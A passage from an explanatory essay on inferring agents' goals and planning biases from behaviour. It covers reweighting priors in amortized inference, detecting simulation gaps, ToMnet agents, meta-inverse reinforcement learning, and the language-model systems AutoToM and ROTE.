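A type that is merely rare in training causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose one agent in 1,000 was a nearest-taker, and the correct posterior for a nearest-taker after the walk is 0.4%. If the network gave 0.2% instead, its average loss on such walks would rise by less than 0.001, so training would hardly correct the error. But if a user reweights to $e=0.2$, the correct posterior becomes 50%, while the network's becomes 33%.

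The rule takes the new prior as given. If two agents behave identically in every maze, no recorded walk can be evidence against the odds the user sets between them.

### Methods for larger sets of agents

Changing the prior over three kinds of agent takes only a few multiplications. If an agent's description has several continuous parts, such as four object rewards, a movement penalty and a $\beta$, a network typically returns samples from the posterior. To change the prior in this case, one can draw many samples and resample them with probabilities proportional to the ratio of the new prior to the old one. This works when the old and new posteriors overlap, but not when the new posterior lies where few of the old samples fell.

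*Spectra* measured this by training a classifier to tell a method's samples from correct ones, so 50% accuracy means the two are indistinguishable. When the new prior was much narrower than the old one, the classifier's accuracy on resampled data was 54% for a problem with two parameters and 99.8% for one with ten. The ten-parameter result was about the same as for unadjusted samples.

Elsemüller and colleagues avoid the problem by planning for it before training:

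1. Choose a range of priors, and a setting $C$ that says which one is in use.
2. For each training example, draw $C$, then draw the hidden parameters from the prior it specifies, and run the simulator.
3. Train the network to infer the parameters from both the data and $C$, with the loss $-\log q(\theta\mid x,C)$ averaged over all the settings.
4. When using the network, change $C$ to see the answer under another prior.

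In a test on a model of the early spread of COVID-19, Elsemüller and colleagues trained one network on 16,384 simulations to cover the whole range of priors. They estimate that checking 1,000 priors would take 26 minutes with this network, compared with nearly four days with a separate network for each. Its average error was slightly higher than that of a network trained for one prior (5.53 versus 5.42).

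In the nearest-object example, a designer could draw a new value of $e$ for each training agent, make that agent a nearest-taker with probability $e$, and give the network $e$ as an input. If a user then lowered $e$ from 0.2 to 0.02, the probability for blue would rise from 0.625 to 0.94, even if the network had no output for planners.

$C$ can also switch the simulator. In a second test, it selected one of several climate models, an emissions scenario and a prior. The forecast for when warming will reach 1.5 °C depended on the climate model but hardly at all on the scenario or the prior. With simulated agents, $C$ could switch from a Boltzmann-rational planner to a short-sighted one to show whether the inferred goal changes. However, the designer has to include every option in training, so a bias nobody thought of is still missing.

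*PriorGuide* allows a user to choose the new prior after training. It works with a *diffusion model*, a network that produces a sample by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. At each step, the network gives a *score*, the direction in which the log probability of the current noisy sample rises fastest. To sample from the new posterior, the user adds a correction to that score:

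$$\nabla_{\theta_t}\log \mathbb{E}\big[r(\theta_0)\mid\theta_t,x\big]$$

where $\theta_t$ is the noisy sample, $\theta_0$ the clean one it will become, $x$ the observed data, and $r$ the ratio of the new prior to the old. The correction steers the sample towards values that the new prior favours more. Calculating it exactly would mean finishing the sample many times over at every step, so the method treats the possible clean samples as a bell curve and approximates $r$ by a sum of bell curves. Extra corrective steps reduce the resulting error but take more computation.

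One of its test problems modeled how people combine what they see and hear. When the new prior was narrow, the correction lowered the classifier's accuracy from 98% to 72%, so the samples were better but still distinguishable from correct ones. When the change of prior was mild, the correction did not help (86% before and 88% after).

Zang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Guidance for Prior Change via Density Ratio Estimation*, replace the bell-curve approximations with a second, smaller network. It learns how much more probable each combination of noisy sample and data is under the new prior than under the old, and the gradient of the log of that ratio is the correction. No new simulations are necessary, because an average over the new population equals a weighted average over the old one:

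$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(\theta,x)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[r(\theta)\,f(\theta,x)]$$

On two problems where the old and new priors overlapped poorly, the classifier was right about 58% and 54% of the time for this method, compared with 69% and 65% for *PriorGuide*. The method did badly on two other problems and needs a new small network for every new prior. Zang and colleagues argue that adding noise makes their estimates more stable when the two priors cover different values. That may help with rare agents, but the equation only reweights agents that the simulator produced, so it can't add missing ones.

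*Spectra* shows that for one family of changes the corrected score needs neither an approximation nor a second network. The ratio must have the form $\exp(c+a^{\top}\theta-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2)$. The new score at a noisy point $z$, with noise variance $\tau$, is then

$$s_{\text{new}}(z,\tau)=\frac{a-\kappa z}{1+\kappa\tau}+\frac{1}{1+\kappa\tau}\;s_{\text{old}}\!\left(\frac{z+\tau a}{1+\kappa\tau},\,\frac{\tau}{1+\kappa\tau}\right)$$

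Suppose a designer drew $\ln\beta$ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a user who thinks people are more reliable wants the mean at 1. This raises the median $\beta$ from 1 to 2.7. The ratio is $\exp(\theta-\tfrac12)$, so $a=1$ and $\kappa=0$, and the formula becomes $s_{\text{new}}(z,\tau)=1+s_{\text{old}}(z+\tau,\tau)$. The user evaluates the old network at $z+\tau$ instead of $z$ and adds 1 to its output.

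For other changes, the method represents the ratio as a sum of such terms, which may only approximate it. Sampling was 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as with a sped-up version of *PriorGuide*. On the model of seeing and hearing, with a narrow new prior, the classifier scored 55%, compared with 57.5%.

### What agent populations would require

These methods were built for scientific simulators. Their test problems include epidemics, radio signals and planets passing in front of stars, but none involves inferring goals from an agent's path. To work with simulated agents, the methods that change the prior after training would first need a network with a joint output over goals and planners, trained on labels for both.

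The user also has to know the old prior well enough to calculate the ratio. That is easy for the ToMnet's simplest agents, because Rabinowitz and colleagues published the distributions. It is much harder for agents that are themselves trained networks, or for the Minecraft builders that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to imitate people, because nobody wrote down a probability for each way of making mistakes.

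Some parts of an agent's description, such as its type of planner, are categories, whereas the diffusion methods work with continuous values. A user could reweight the categories by multiplication and use a diffusion method for the rest, but would need a network that provides both kinds of output. *PriorGuide* recommends its method for problems with more than 4 and up to about 20 parameters, which would cover the agents in the ToMnet's mazes but not the $10^{400}$ possible houses in the Minecraft experiment.

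The hardest requirement to meet may be overlap between the training agents and the agents the new prior favors. About 94% of the ToMnet's simplest goal-seeking agents had more than nine tenths of their reward on one object. If a user reweighted the agents to make every split of the reward equally likely, those 94% would share about 0.4% of the total weight, and the remaining 6% would have to supply nearly all the rest. An agent that values all four objects equally would get about 100,000 times its original weight. Such agents are within the support of the training distribution, but the network was trained on very few of them.

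Training a network on the likelihood, the probability of behaviour given a complete description of the agent, makes it independent of the prior. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that the user can then combine the learned likelihood with any prior. However, each new observation requires a slow sampling procedure, which gives up much of the speed that amortized inference was meant to provide. The network still learns only about the kinds of agent in its training data.

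### Behaviour unlike anything in training

Reweighting starts from the network's posterior, so that posterior has to be correct. Real behaviour can differ from anything the simulator produces, a mismatch called a *simulation gap*. Kühmichel and colleagues compare amortized networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard method that samples from a posterior by evaluating the model directly. If MCMC converges, it returns the correct posterior for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. Under a simulation gap, a network's output can deviate from that posterior and may not correspond to any Bayesian update under the model.

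In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) measured this drift with simulated people making quick choices between two options. They trained a network to infer five parameters, such as how much evidence a person collects before choosing. They then replaced 10% of the responses with fast guesses, slow responses like those caused by mind wandering, or both. MCMC and the network used the same model, which ignored these lapses. The table shows the median distance between the MCMC and network posteriors over 100 datasets, where 0 means exact agreement.

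| Responses | Distance between network and MCMC |
|---|---|
| No lapses | 0.25 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 |

Since both methods made the same wrong assumption, the increase comes from the network and adds to whatever error the assumption causes.

With the ToMnet's simplest agents, the assumed model may have no posterior. None of those agents ever walks into a wall, so if a person does so once on the way to the orange object, that path has zero probability under every agent in the population, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The network still returns an answer, which depends on how it happens to generalise.

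Schmitt and colleagues detect such cases from the network's summaries, the short lists of numbers into which it compresses the data before inference. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard bell curve. The user then measures how far the summaries of real data lie from the simulated ones, and flags the real data if the distance is greater than, for example, that of 95% of simulated datasets. The same check could use an agent's character embedding in place of the summaries.

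Whether the test raises an alarm depends on what the summaries retain. In one experiment, the network had to estimate two averages from 100 data points, a task for which two summary numbers are enough. The test missed a change in the spread of the data when the network used two summaries but caught it when the network used four. However, the network with four summaries also made larger errors on the altered data. Similarly, if an embedding recorded only which object an agent consumed, the test would miss the agent's wrong turns.

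The amount of data also matters. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network on a model of the COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, then generated data from three versions of the model that each lacked one component, such as the part for public-health interventions. For the hardest version to detect, the test flagged the data 63% of the time when given one epidemic curve and almost always when given five. A single walk by one person may well be too little data for such a test.

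Disagreement between networks is another warning sign. Elsemüller and colleagues trained 20 networks to compare four models of human decision-making. All 20 were almost perfect on simulated data but gave highly inconsistent answers on real data. The summaries of the real data were also atypical. Agreement would have been weaker evidence that the answers were right, because networks trained on the same simulations can make the same mistake.

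Neither test can detect a wrong explanation of ordinary behaviour. A short-sighted person who walks to the nearest object looks exactly like an agent with a high movement penalty. If the training population contains only agents of the second kind, the summaries are typical and the networks' outputs agree, but all of them wrongly attribute the person's choice to a high movement penalty.

After an alarm, one remedy is to add some odd behaviour to the simulations and train again. Kühmichel and colleagues report that a network trained on corrupted simulations loses some accuracy but becomes much more robust. The designer still has to decide what causes the odd behaviour. Suppose one agent in 100 moves entirely at random. Only such an agent could have walked into the wall, so an ideal network infers that the person's whole path was random and leaves the probability of each favourite at 25%. If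 every agent instead makes a random move 1% of the time, the network infers that the collision was a slip and that the person wants orange.

### Adding real behaviour to the training data

Hämäläinen and colleagues, who train networks on simulated computer users, suggest adding records of real users to the training data and repeating the meta-training as new records arrive. The real users then become part of the training population. If they supply a tenth of the examples, they carry a tenth of the weight in the average loss, so the predictions that minimise that loss give their habits a tenth of the weight in the prior. This can add behaviour that the designer never thought to simulate. But if there are only a few real users, the network may memorise each one individually.

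Their network can use these records because it predicts actions and represents each user by an unlabelled list of numbers. A network that outputs goals would have to be trained on what the real users wanted, which the records don't include. Filling in those goals with the old network or a hand-written planner would carry the old assumptions into the new data.

Unlabelled behaviour can still help a user choose a new prior. Suppose people walk to the nearest of four objects in 70% of mazes, and their favourites are evenly spread and unrelated to the layout. If a share $e$ of people always take the nearest object and the rest always walk to their favourite, then $(1+3e)/4=0.7$, so $e=0.6$. A user could reweight a network trained with $e=0.2$ to match, which would lower the probability that the agent in the example likes blue best from 0.625 to 0.36. But the walks don't show why people take the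 nearest object. If four in five of the simulated nearest-takers dislike walking and the rest plan only a few steps ahead, tripling the share of both groups leaves the designer's four-to-one split unchanged.

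## Whether simulation removes the rationality assumption or relocates it

Suppose a designer simulates agents that take the nearest object, making four in five of them dislike walking and giving the rest short planning horizons. This mix is an assumption about rationality, because it determines how often an agent that takes the nearest object is getting what it wants. One hope is that training on simulated agents removes such assumptions, because the network learns how agents behave from examples and nobody has to write a formula. A sceptic can reply that the assumption has only moved from the formula into the choice of agents, and a harsher critic would add that it is now harder to find.

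### Agents whose behaviour nobody wrote

The claim that simulation removes the rationality assumption is hard to defend for the ToMnet's simplest goal-seeking agents, because their programmers gave them an algorithm that plans perfectly. The claim is much stronger for the later agents, which Rabinowitz and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. These agents are neural networks that adjusted their behaviour over more than 100 million steps to earn more reward. The researchers chose the rewards and what each agent could see, but they didn't program a way of searching the maze.

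The 120 training agents belonged to three species, which developed different habits. From a few past episodes, without species labels, the ToMnet predicted that a blind agent would keep going until it hit a wall and then turn. It predicted that a sighted agent without memory would consume any object it came across, and that one with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal. An observer who assumed perfect planning might conclude that the agents without memory like every object equally, although each was trained with a reward for only one.

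The ToMnet's two unexpected groups of agents without memory followed walls, one by the left-hand rule and the other by the right-hand rule. These are classic ways to explore a maze without remembering it. Someone writing simulated agents by hand could easily have left them out.

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to see whether children understand false beliefs. Sally leaves an object somewhere, another person moves it while she is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a maze version in which an agent sees its favourite object, which is blue, then walks away to reach a subgoal. When it arrives, the objects may swap places. If the blue object's old position is within two squares, the agent can see the swap and becomes much less likely to turn back. If the position is farther away, the agent can't see the swap and its next move doesn't change.

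The ToMnet predicted the same pattern, even though its input shows the whole maze, including the swap. In a wider test on ordinary mazes, the results were much the same when the ToMnet had trained only on episodes without swaps. It had no built-in rule about what agents can see, but presumably it had learned that these agents respond only to what is near them, which is enough to predict that a distant swap makes no immediate difference.

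Rabinowitz and colleagues used the same basic network for random agents, perfect planners and trained agents, changing only its capacity. So the rationality assumption is not built into the network's design, and to that extent simulation does remove it.

### What the trained agents still assumed

The network's expectations nevertheless depend on the agents it trained on, and training on rational agents leads it to expect rational behaviour. Without any past behaviour to observe, a ToMnet trained on random agents should favour no action, but one trained on perfect planners predicted that an agent would move away from the corners and consume the only object within reach. When an agent that preferred pink was shut in with a blue object, the network predicted that it would take the blue one, which ends the episode and its penalties.

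For the agents trained by reinforcement learning, the assumptions are in the rewards and the training procedure. Each agent received 1 for reaching the subgoal, 1 for its favourite object and nothing for the other objects. It lost 0.005 per move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. Every agent therefore had one favourite object, all agents received the same reward for their favourites, and the penalty for moving was fixed. Training then pushed each agent's behaviour towards higher reward.

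The agents were competent partly because the researchers also selected them by performance. For each combination of network design and field of view, they trained 33 networks from different random starting points and kept the 20 with the highest average reward. If 10 of the 33 had learned a habit that lowered their reward, such as circling the same wall, all 10 could have been among the 13 dropped, and the ToMnet would have had no examples of that habit.

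Swapping the colours in each network's input to produce different favourites adds another assumption, that every favourite comes with exactly the same set of habits. The simulated population therefore has no agents that behave like people who are careful when they fetch medicine but careless when they fetch snacks.

When a simulated agent is labelled as preferring blue, the label describes the reward it was trained on. Suppose an agent trained to seek blue takes the first object it sees, whatever the colour. If we go by that label, the agent wants blue and is bad at getting it, but someone who knew only its behaviour might say it wants any object. Treating the training reward as the goal attributes every failure to earn that reward to the planner. This is a reasonable convention, but it is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

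Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar proposal for people. Work on *computational rationality* treats many biases as the best use of limited thinking power in some past range of environments. If this approach worked, it would supply a prior over human planners without anyone having to judge which habits are mistakes. They reply that the approach looks extremely difficult in practice and assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. On that assumption, a couple who use contraception are making a planning error.

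The ToMnet can avoid this question as long as it is used only to predict behaviour. Inferring a goal from it also requires a distribution over planners, which a population of trained agents provides just as a hand-written population does. With trained agents, the designer specifies that distribution indirectly, through rewards, limits on sight and memory, and a rule for discarding failures.

### Learning the prior from demonstrations

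Someone who thinks simulation removes the rationality assumption could suggest that designers learn the prior from recorded behaviour instead of inventing agents. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning does this for goals. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that has to infer a reward function from a handful of demonstrations. Very different reward functions can fit so few examples. But household tasks share requirements such as avoiding obstacles, so the robot can learn from demonstrations of other tasks which reward functions to expect.

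Their method trains a network that turns images into rewards. It looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a small adjustment to a new task's demonstrations gives a good reward function:

$$\phi=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\phi$ holds the adjusted weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $L$ is the loss on the new demonstrations. Meta-training changes $\theta$ so that $\phi$ also fits other demonstrations of the same task.

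A simple case shows why the starting point acts as a prior. Suppose the only unknown is the reward for hitting an obstacle. Meta-training starts the estimate at −1, the new demonstrations alone fit −3 best, and the loss is quadratic. If one step covers a fifth of the distance, the estimate moves to −1.4. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a bell-shaped prior centred on −1 that is four times as precise as the new evidence, since $(4\times(-1)+1\times(-3))/5=-1.4$. After 20 such steps, the starting point has only about 1% of the weight. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence is rough for deep networks.

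The learned prior helped a robot in simulated houses fetch an object and carry it to another place, after five demonstrations of a task it hadn't trained on. Planning with the inferred reward succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 42% when the network learned each task from scratch and 37% when one network was trained on all the earlier tasks and then adjusted.

So the prior over goals can come from data. The planner, however, is still a formula. Xu and colleagues assume that every demonstration follows the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a path $\tau$ depends on its total reward $R(\tau)$:

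$$p(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau))$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path with one unit less reward is 2.7 times rarer, for every person and every task.

If the demonstrators share a bias, this model treats it as a shared desire. Suppose people often overlook distant objects, so they take the nearer of two equally valued objects nine times out of ten. The formula can produce odds of nine to one only if the nearer object is worth $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, more than the other. The same habit appears in every training task, so meta-training will tend to encode a preference for nearby objects in the starting weights. The system will then predict that the next person prefers nearby objects, and more demonstrations from people with the same habit will only reinforce this.

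Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, need even less information from the designer. Their demonstrations are unlabelled and come from a mixture of tasks. One network uses a single demonstration to infer a hidden variable that represents the task, and another turns that variable into a reward function. They don't assume anyone knows how common each task is, but they do assume the expert maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times the randomness of its actions. They set $\alpha$ to 1 "without loss of generality".

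For one person, that is correct. Dividing all the rewards by $\alpha$ leaves the person's behaviour and the order of their preferences unchanged. But fixing $\alpha$ loses information when it differs between people. Suppose one person values an object at 2 and has $\alpha=2$, while another values it at 1 and has $\alpha=1$. Offered that object or a worthless one, both choose it 73% of the time. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the inferred value is 1 for both, because the first person's more erratic choices hide their stronger preference. An assistant with only one such object to give away would have no reason to give it to the person who wants it more.

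Learning the planner from the demonstrations as well would remove the formula. But Shah and colleagues found that a planner learned jointly with the rewards, without first being trained on simulated optimal agents, can predict behaviour well even when the inferred goals are nearly worthless. Both of these methods therefore learn from data which goals are common, but rely on the designer to define what counts as pursuing a goal badly.

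### How a critic would find the assumption

An observer that uses the formula of Baker and colleagues does not allow for people who look only three steps ahead. A critic can see this from the formula's definition of $Q$, the value of an action, which includes the whole route to the goal.

When a script generates the agents, a critic has to find the planner in the code. The ToMnet's simplest agents plan by value iteration with a discount factor of 1, so simulating them doesn't remove the rationality assumption. Other assumptions are harder to spot. For example, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01 means that nearly every agent has a single favourite, which isn't obvious from the number.

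A population of trained networks has no setting for the planning horizon. Agents with a small window and no memory may often act as if short-sighted. To check, the critic would have to obtain the networks, run them in suitable mazes and classify what they do. Reading the training code wouldn't be enough, because habits also depend on chance. The 40 training agents of each species came from 10 separately trained networks. If a habit arises in one training run out of 20, the probability that none of those 10 networks has it is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

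The wall-followers therefore support the view that simulation removes the rationality assumption, because nobody programmed their behavior. They also support the charge that simulation conceals the assumption, because Rabinowitz and colleagues built this population and learned what was in it only by studying a second network's predictions.

The best defence of simulation is that its code can be audited and changed. A critic who suspects that short-sighted planners matter can replace value iteration with a three-step search, generate new agents, retrain the network and see whether the inferred goals change. Methods for changing a prior after training can sometimes make retraining unnecessary. Simulation also widens the range of assumptions that people can test, because a simulator can include forgetful or distracted agents whose behaviour is too complicated to express as a likelihood.

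Choices are also easy to miss in written formulas. For example, the effects of low stakes and duplicate routes on a Boltzmann-rational agent are not obvious from its formula. The paper by Yu and colleagues sets $\alpha$ to 1 in half a sentence, and a reader could easily mistake this choice for notation.

This reply works well for scripted agents but less well for trained ones, which take a lot of compute to vary. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 660 networks, and at 100 million steps each, a new population of that size would take 66 billion steps. A critic also can't set a trained agent's habits directly. To get a population with more wall-followers, they would have to change the rewards, the field of view or the selection rule, and then check which habits emerged.

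### Models built for each case

If simulation were the reason the prior is hidden, the prior should be visible in a system that writes out its model of each agent. Two recent systems write out such models without training on simulated agents chosen by a designer, and both take their hypotheses from a language model.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates the inverse planning that Baker and colleagues did by hand. In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them, and she starts arranging a bouquet with those roses. To infer whether she believes they are fresh, AutoToM first builds a small model containing the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. A language model proposes possible values for each variable and estimates how likely each is given the others. This gives a 50% probability that she believes the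 roses are fresh. The system then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, and the probability rises to 97%.

That rise depends on an assumption about how people act. If a florist who thinks the roses are fresh will certainly use them, and a share $s$ of those who know about the damage will use them anyway, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $1/(1+s)$ that a florist who uses the roses thinks they are fresh. An answer of 97% corresponds to $s=3\%$. If three in ten florists would knowingly use damaged roses, because they were careless or short of stock, the answer should be 77%.

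Part of this assumption is easy to find, because the language model is told in plain English that a person will act on their beliefs and that "any action that does not align with the belief is very unlikely". The only exception is for people who want to hinder others. The list of possible models is also explicit. At each moment the system chooses among 30 combinations of action or speech, belief, observation and goal. None includes a planning horizon, an error rate or a bias.

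Adding such a variable to the list might not help, because of the way the system chooses between models. It gives each model a utility

$$U=-H-0.02\,n$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer, which is lowest when the model is most certain, and $n$ is the number of hidden variables. Take the agent that walks to a nearby blue object, in a population where 20% of agents always take the nearest of four. A model with only a goal is sure that blue is the favourite, so its utility is −0.02. A model that also allows for nearest-takers gives blue 62.5% and each other object 12.5%. Its entropy is 1.07 and its utility is −1.11. The rule prefers the first model, which is more confident because it leaves out the bias.

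Zhang and colleagues report 81% accuracy for AutoToM across five test sets, compared with 63% for the same language model, GPT-4o, without the added structure. Models they specified by hand scored 83%. This is good evidence that AutoToM can find a suitable structure for these questions, but the answer keys can contain the same assumption about behaviour. In one question, Mark is looking for salmon. He has opened the stove and four kitchen cabinets, and he is about to open the microwave. The correct answer is that he thinks the salmon is in there, and AutoToM gives this a probability of 99.8%. A person checking every container in turn would do the same without expecting to find it there. Programs generated most of these test sets, and Zhang and colleagues call for a careful look at the biases this may introduce.

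Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, go further towards removing rationality. They point out that much everyday behaviour follows routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, and that an observer can predict it without inferring anybody's goals. In their system, called ROTE, a language model reads a record of someone's moves and writes about 30 short Python programs that might have produced them. Bayes' rule then weights the programs:

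$$p(\lambda\mid h)\propto p(\lambda)\prod_i p(a_i\mid o_i,\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a program, $h$ the record, and $a_i$ the action after observation $o_i$. The action that a program predicts gets probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the other actions share $\varepsilon$ equally. A program can contain any systematic habit, whether or not it serves a purpose, so nothing in this equation requires the person to be rational.

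In a grid world with six possible actions, Jha and colleagues had ten people carry out ten routines, such as patrolling the edge. ROTE predicted their next ten moves with up to 33% accuracy, compared with 18% when a language model predicted the moves directly, and it predicted single moves about as well as other people did. However, the participants had been told to follow routines, which is the behaviour ROTE assumes. People still predicted better than ROTE on tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. AutoToM got 16%, about what random guessing would score, but it ran on a much smaller language model than GPT-4o, so its score is weak evidence about its approach.

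ROTE avoids the rationality assumption by not inferring goals. One scripted agent in the study patrols the edge of the grid but leaves it to go around coloured blocks, because it believes touching them carries a penalty. A program with the rule "follow the edge and go around blocks" could predict its path very well. The same program would also fit an agent that dislikes the blocks themselves. If both agents were told that the blocks were harmless, only the first should start walking over them.

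Jha and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are dispositions to act, predicting an agent's decision states and how they change amounts to inferring its beliefs. That may hold for a program that covers every situation, including what the agent would do after hearing that the blocks are harmless, but a program inferred from 20 moves on one grid doesn't cover that case.

ROTE also needs a prior over programs, which comes from the language model. The prior $p(\lambda)$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote the program, so longer programs tend to start with lower probabilities. If tokens have an average probability of 0.9, a habit that takes 100 extra tokens to describe makes a program about 38,000 times less probable. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, each extra move that the program predicts correctly multiplies its weight by 45, so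 a program with the habit must predict three more moves correctly to offset its lower prior.

The language model assigns these probabilities after processing the person's moves. The moves therefore count twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihood, and the prior changes with every person observed. Unlike the ToMnet, ROTE has no single prior that a user could see by giving it an empty history.

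Critics can vary the instructions in both systems, and Jha and colleagues did so in a simulated household where agents do chores. With one language model, requiring every program to follow a fixed set of states lowered accuracy from 54% to 44%. With another, accuracy rose from 44% to 51%, but the margins of error were wide enough that the rise could be chance. The effect of a written assumption may therefore depend on unwritten assumptions about people built into the language model.

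An assumption about rationality can therefore be hidden even without simulation. The script for the ToMnet's simplest agents at least specifies what share of them receive the high penalty, and a critic can change that share. AutoToM's instructions describe some actions as "very unlikely", but the language model supplies the number used in Bayes' rule.
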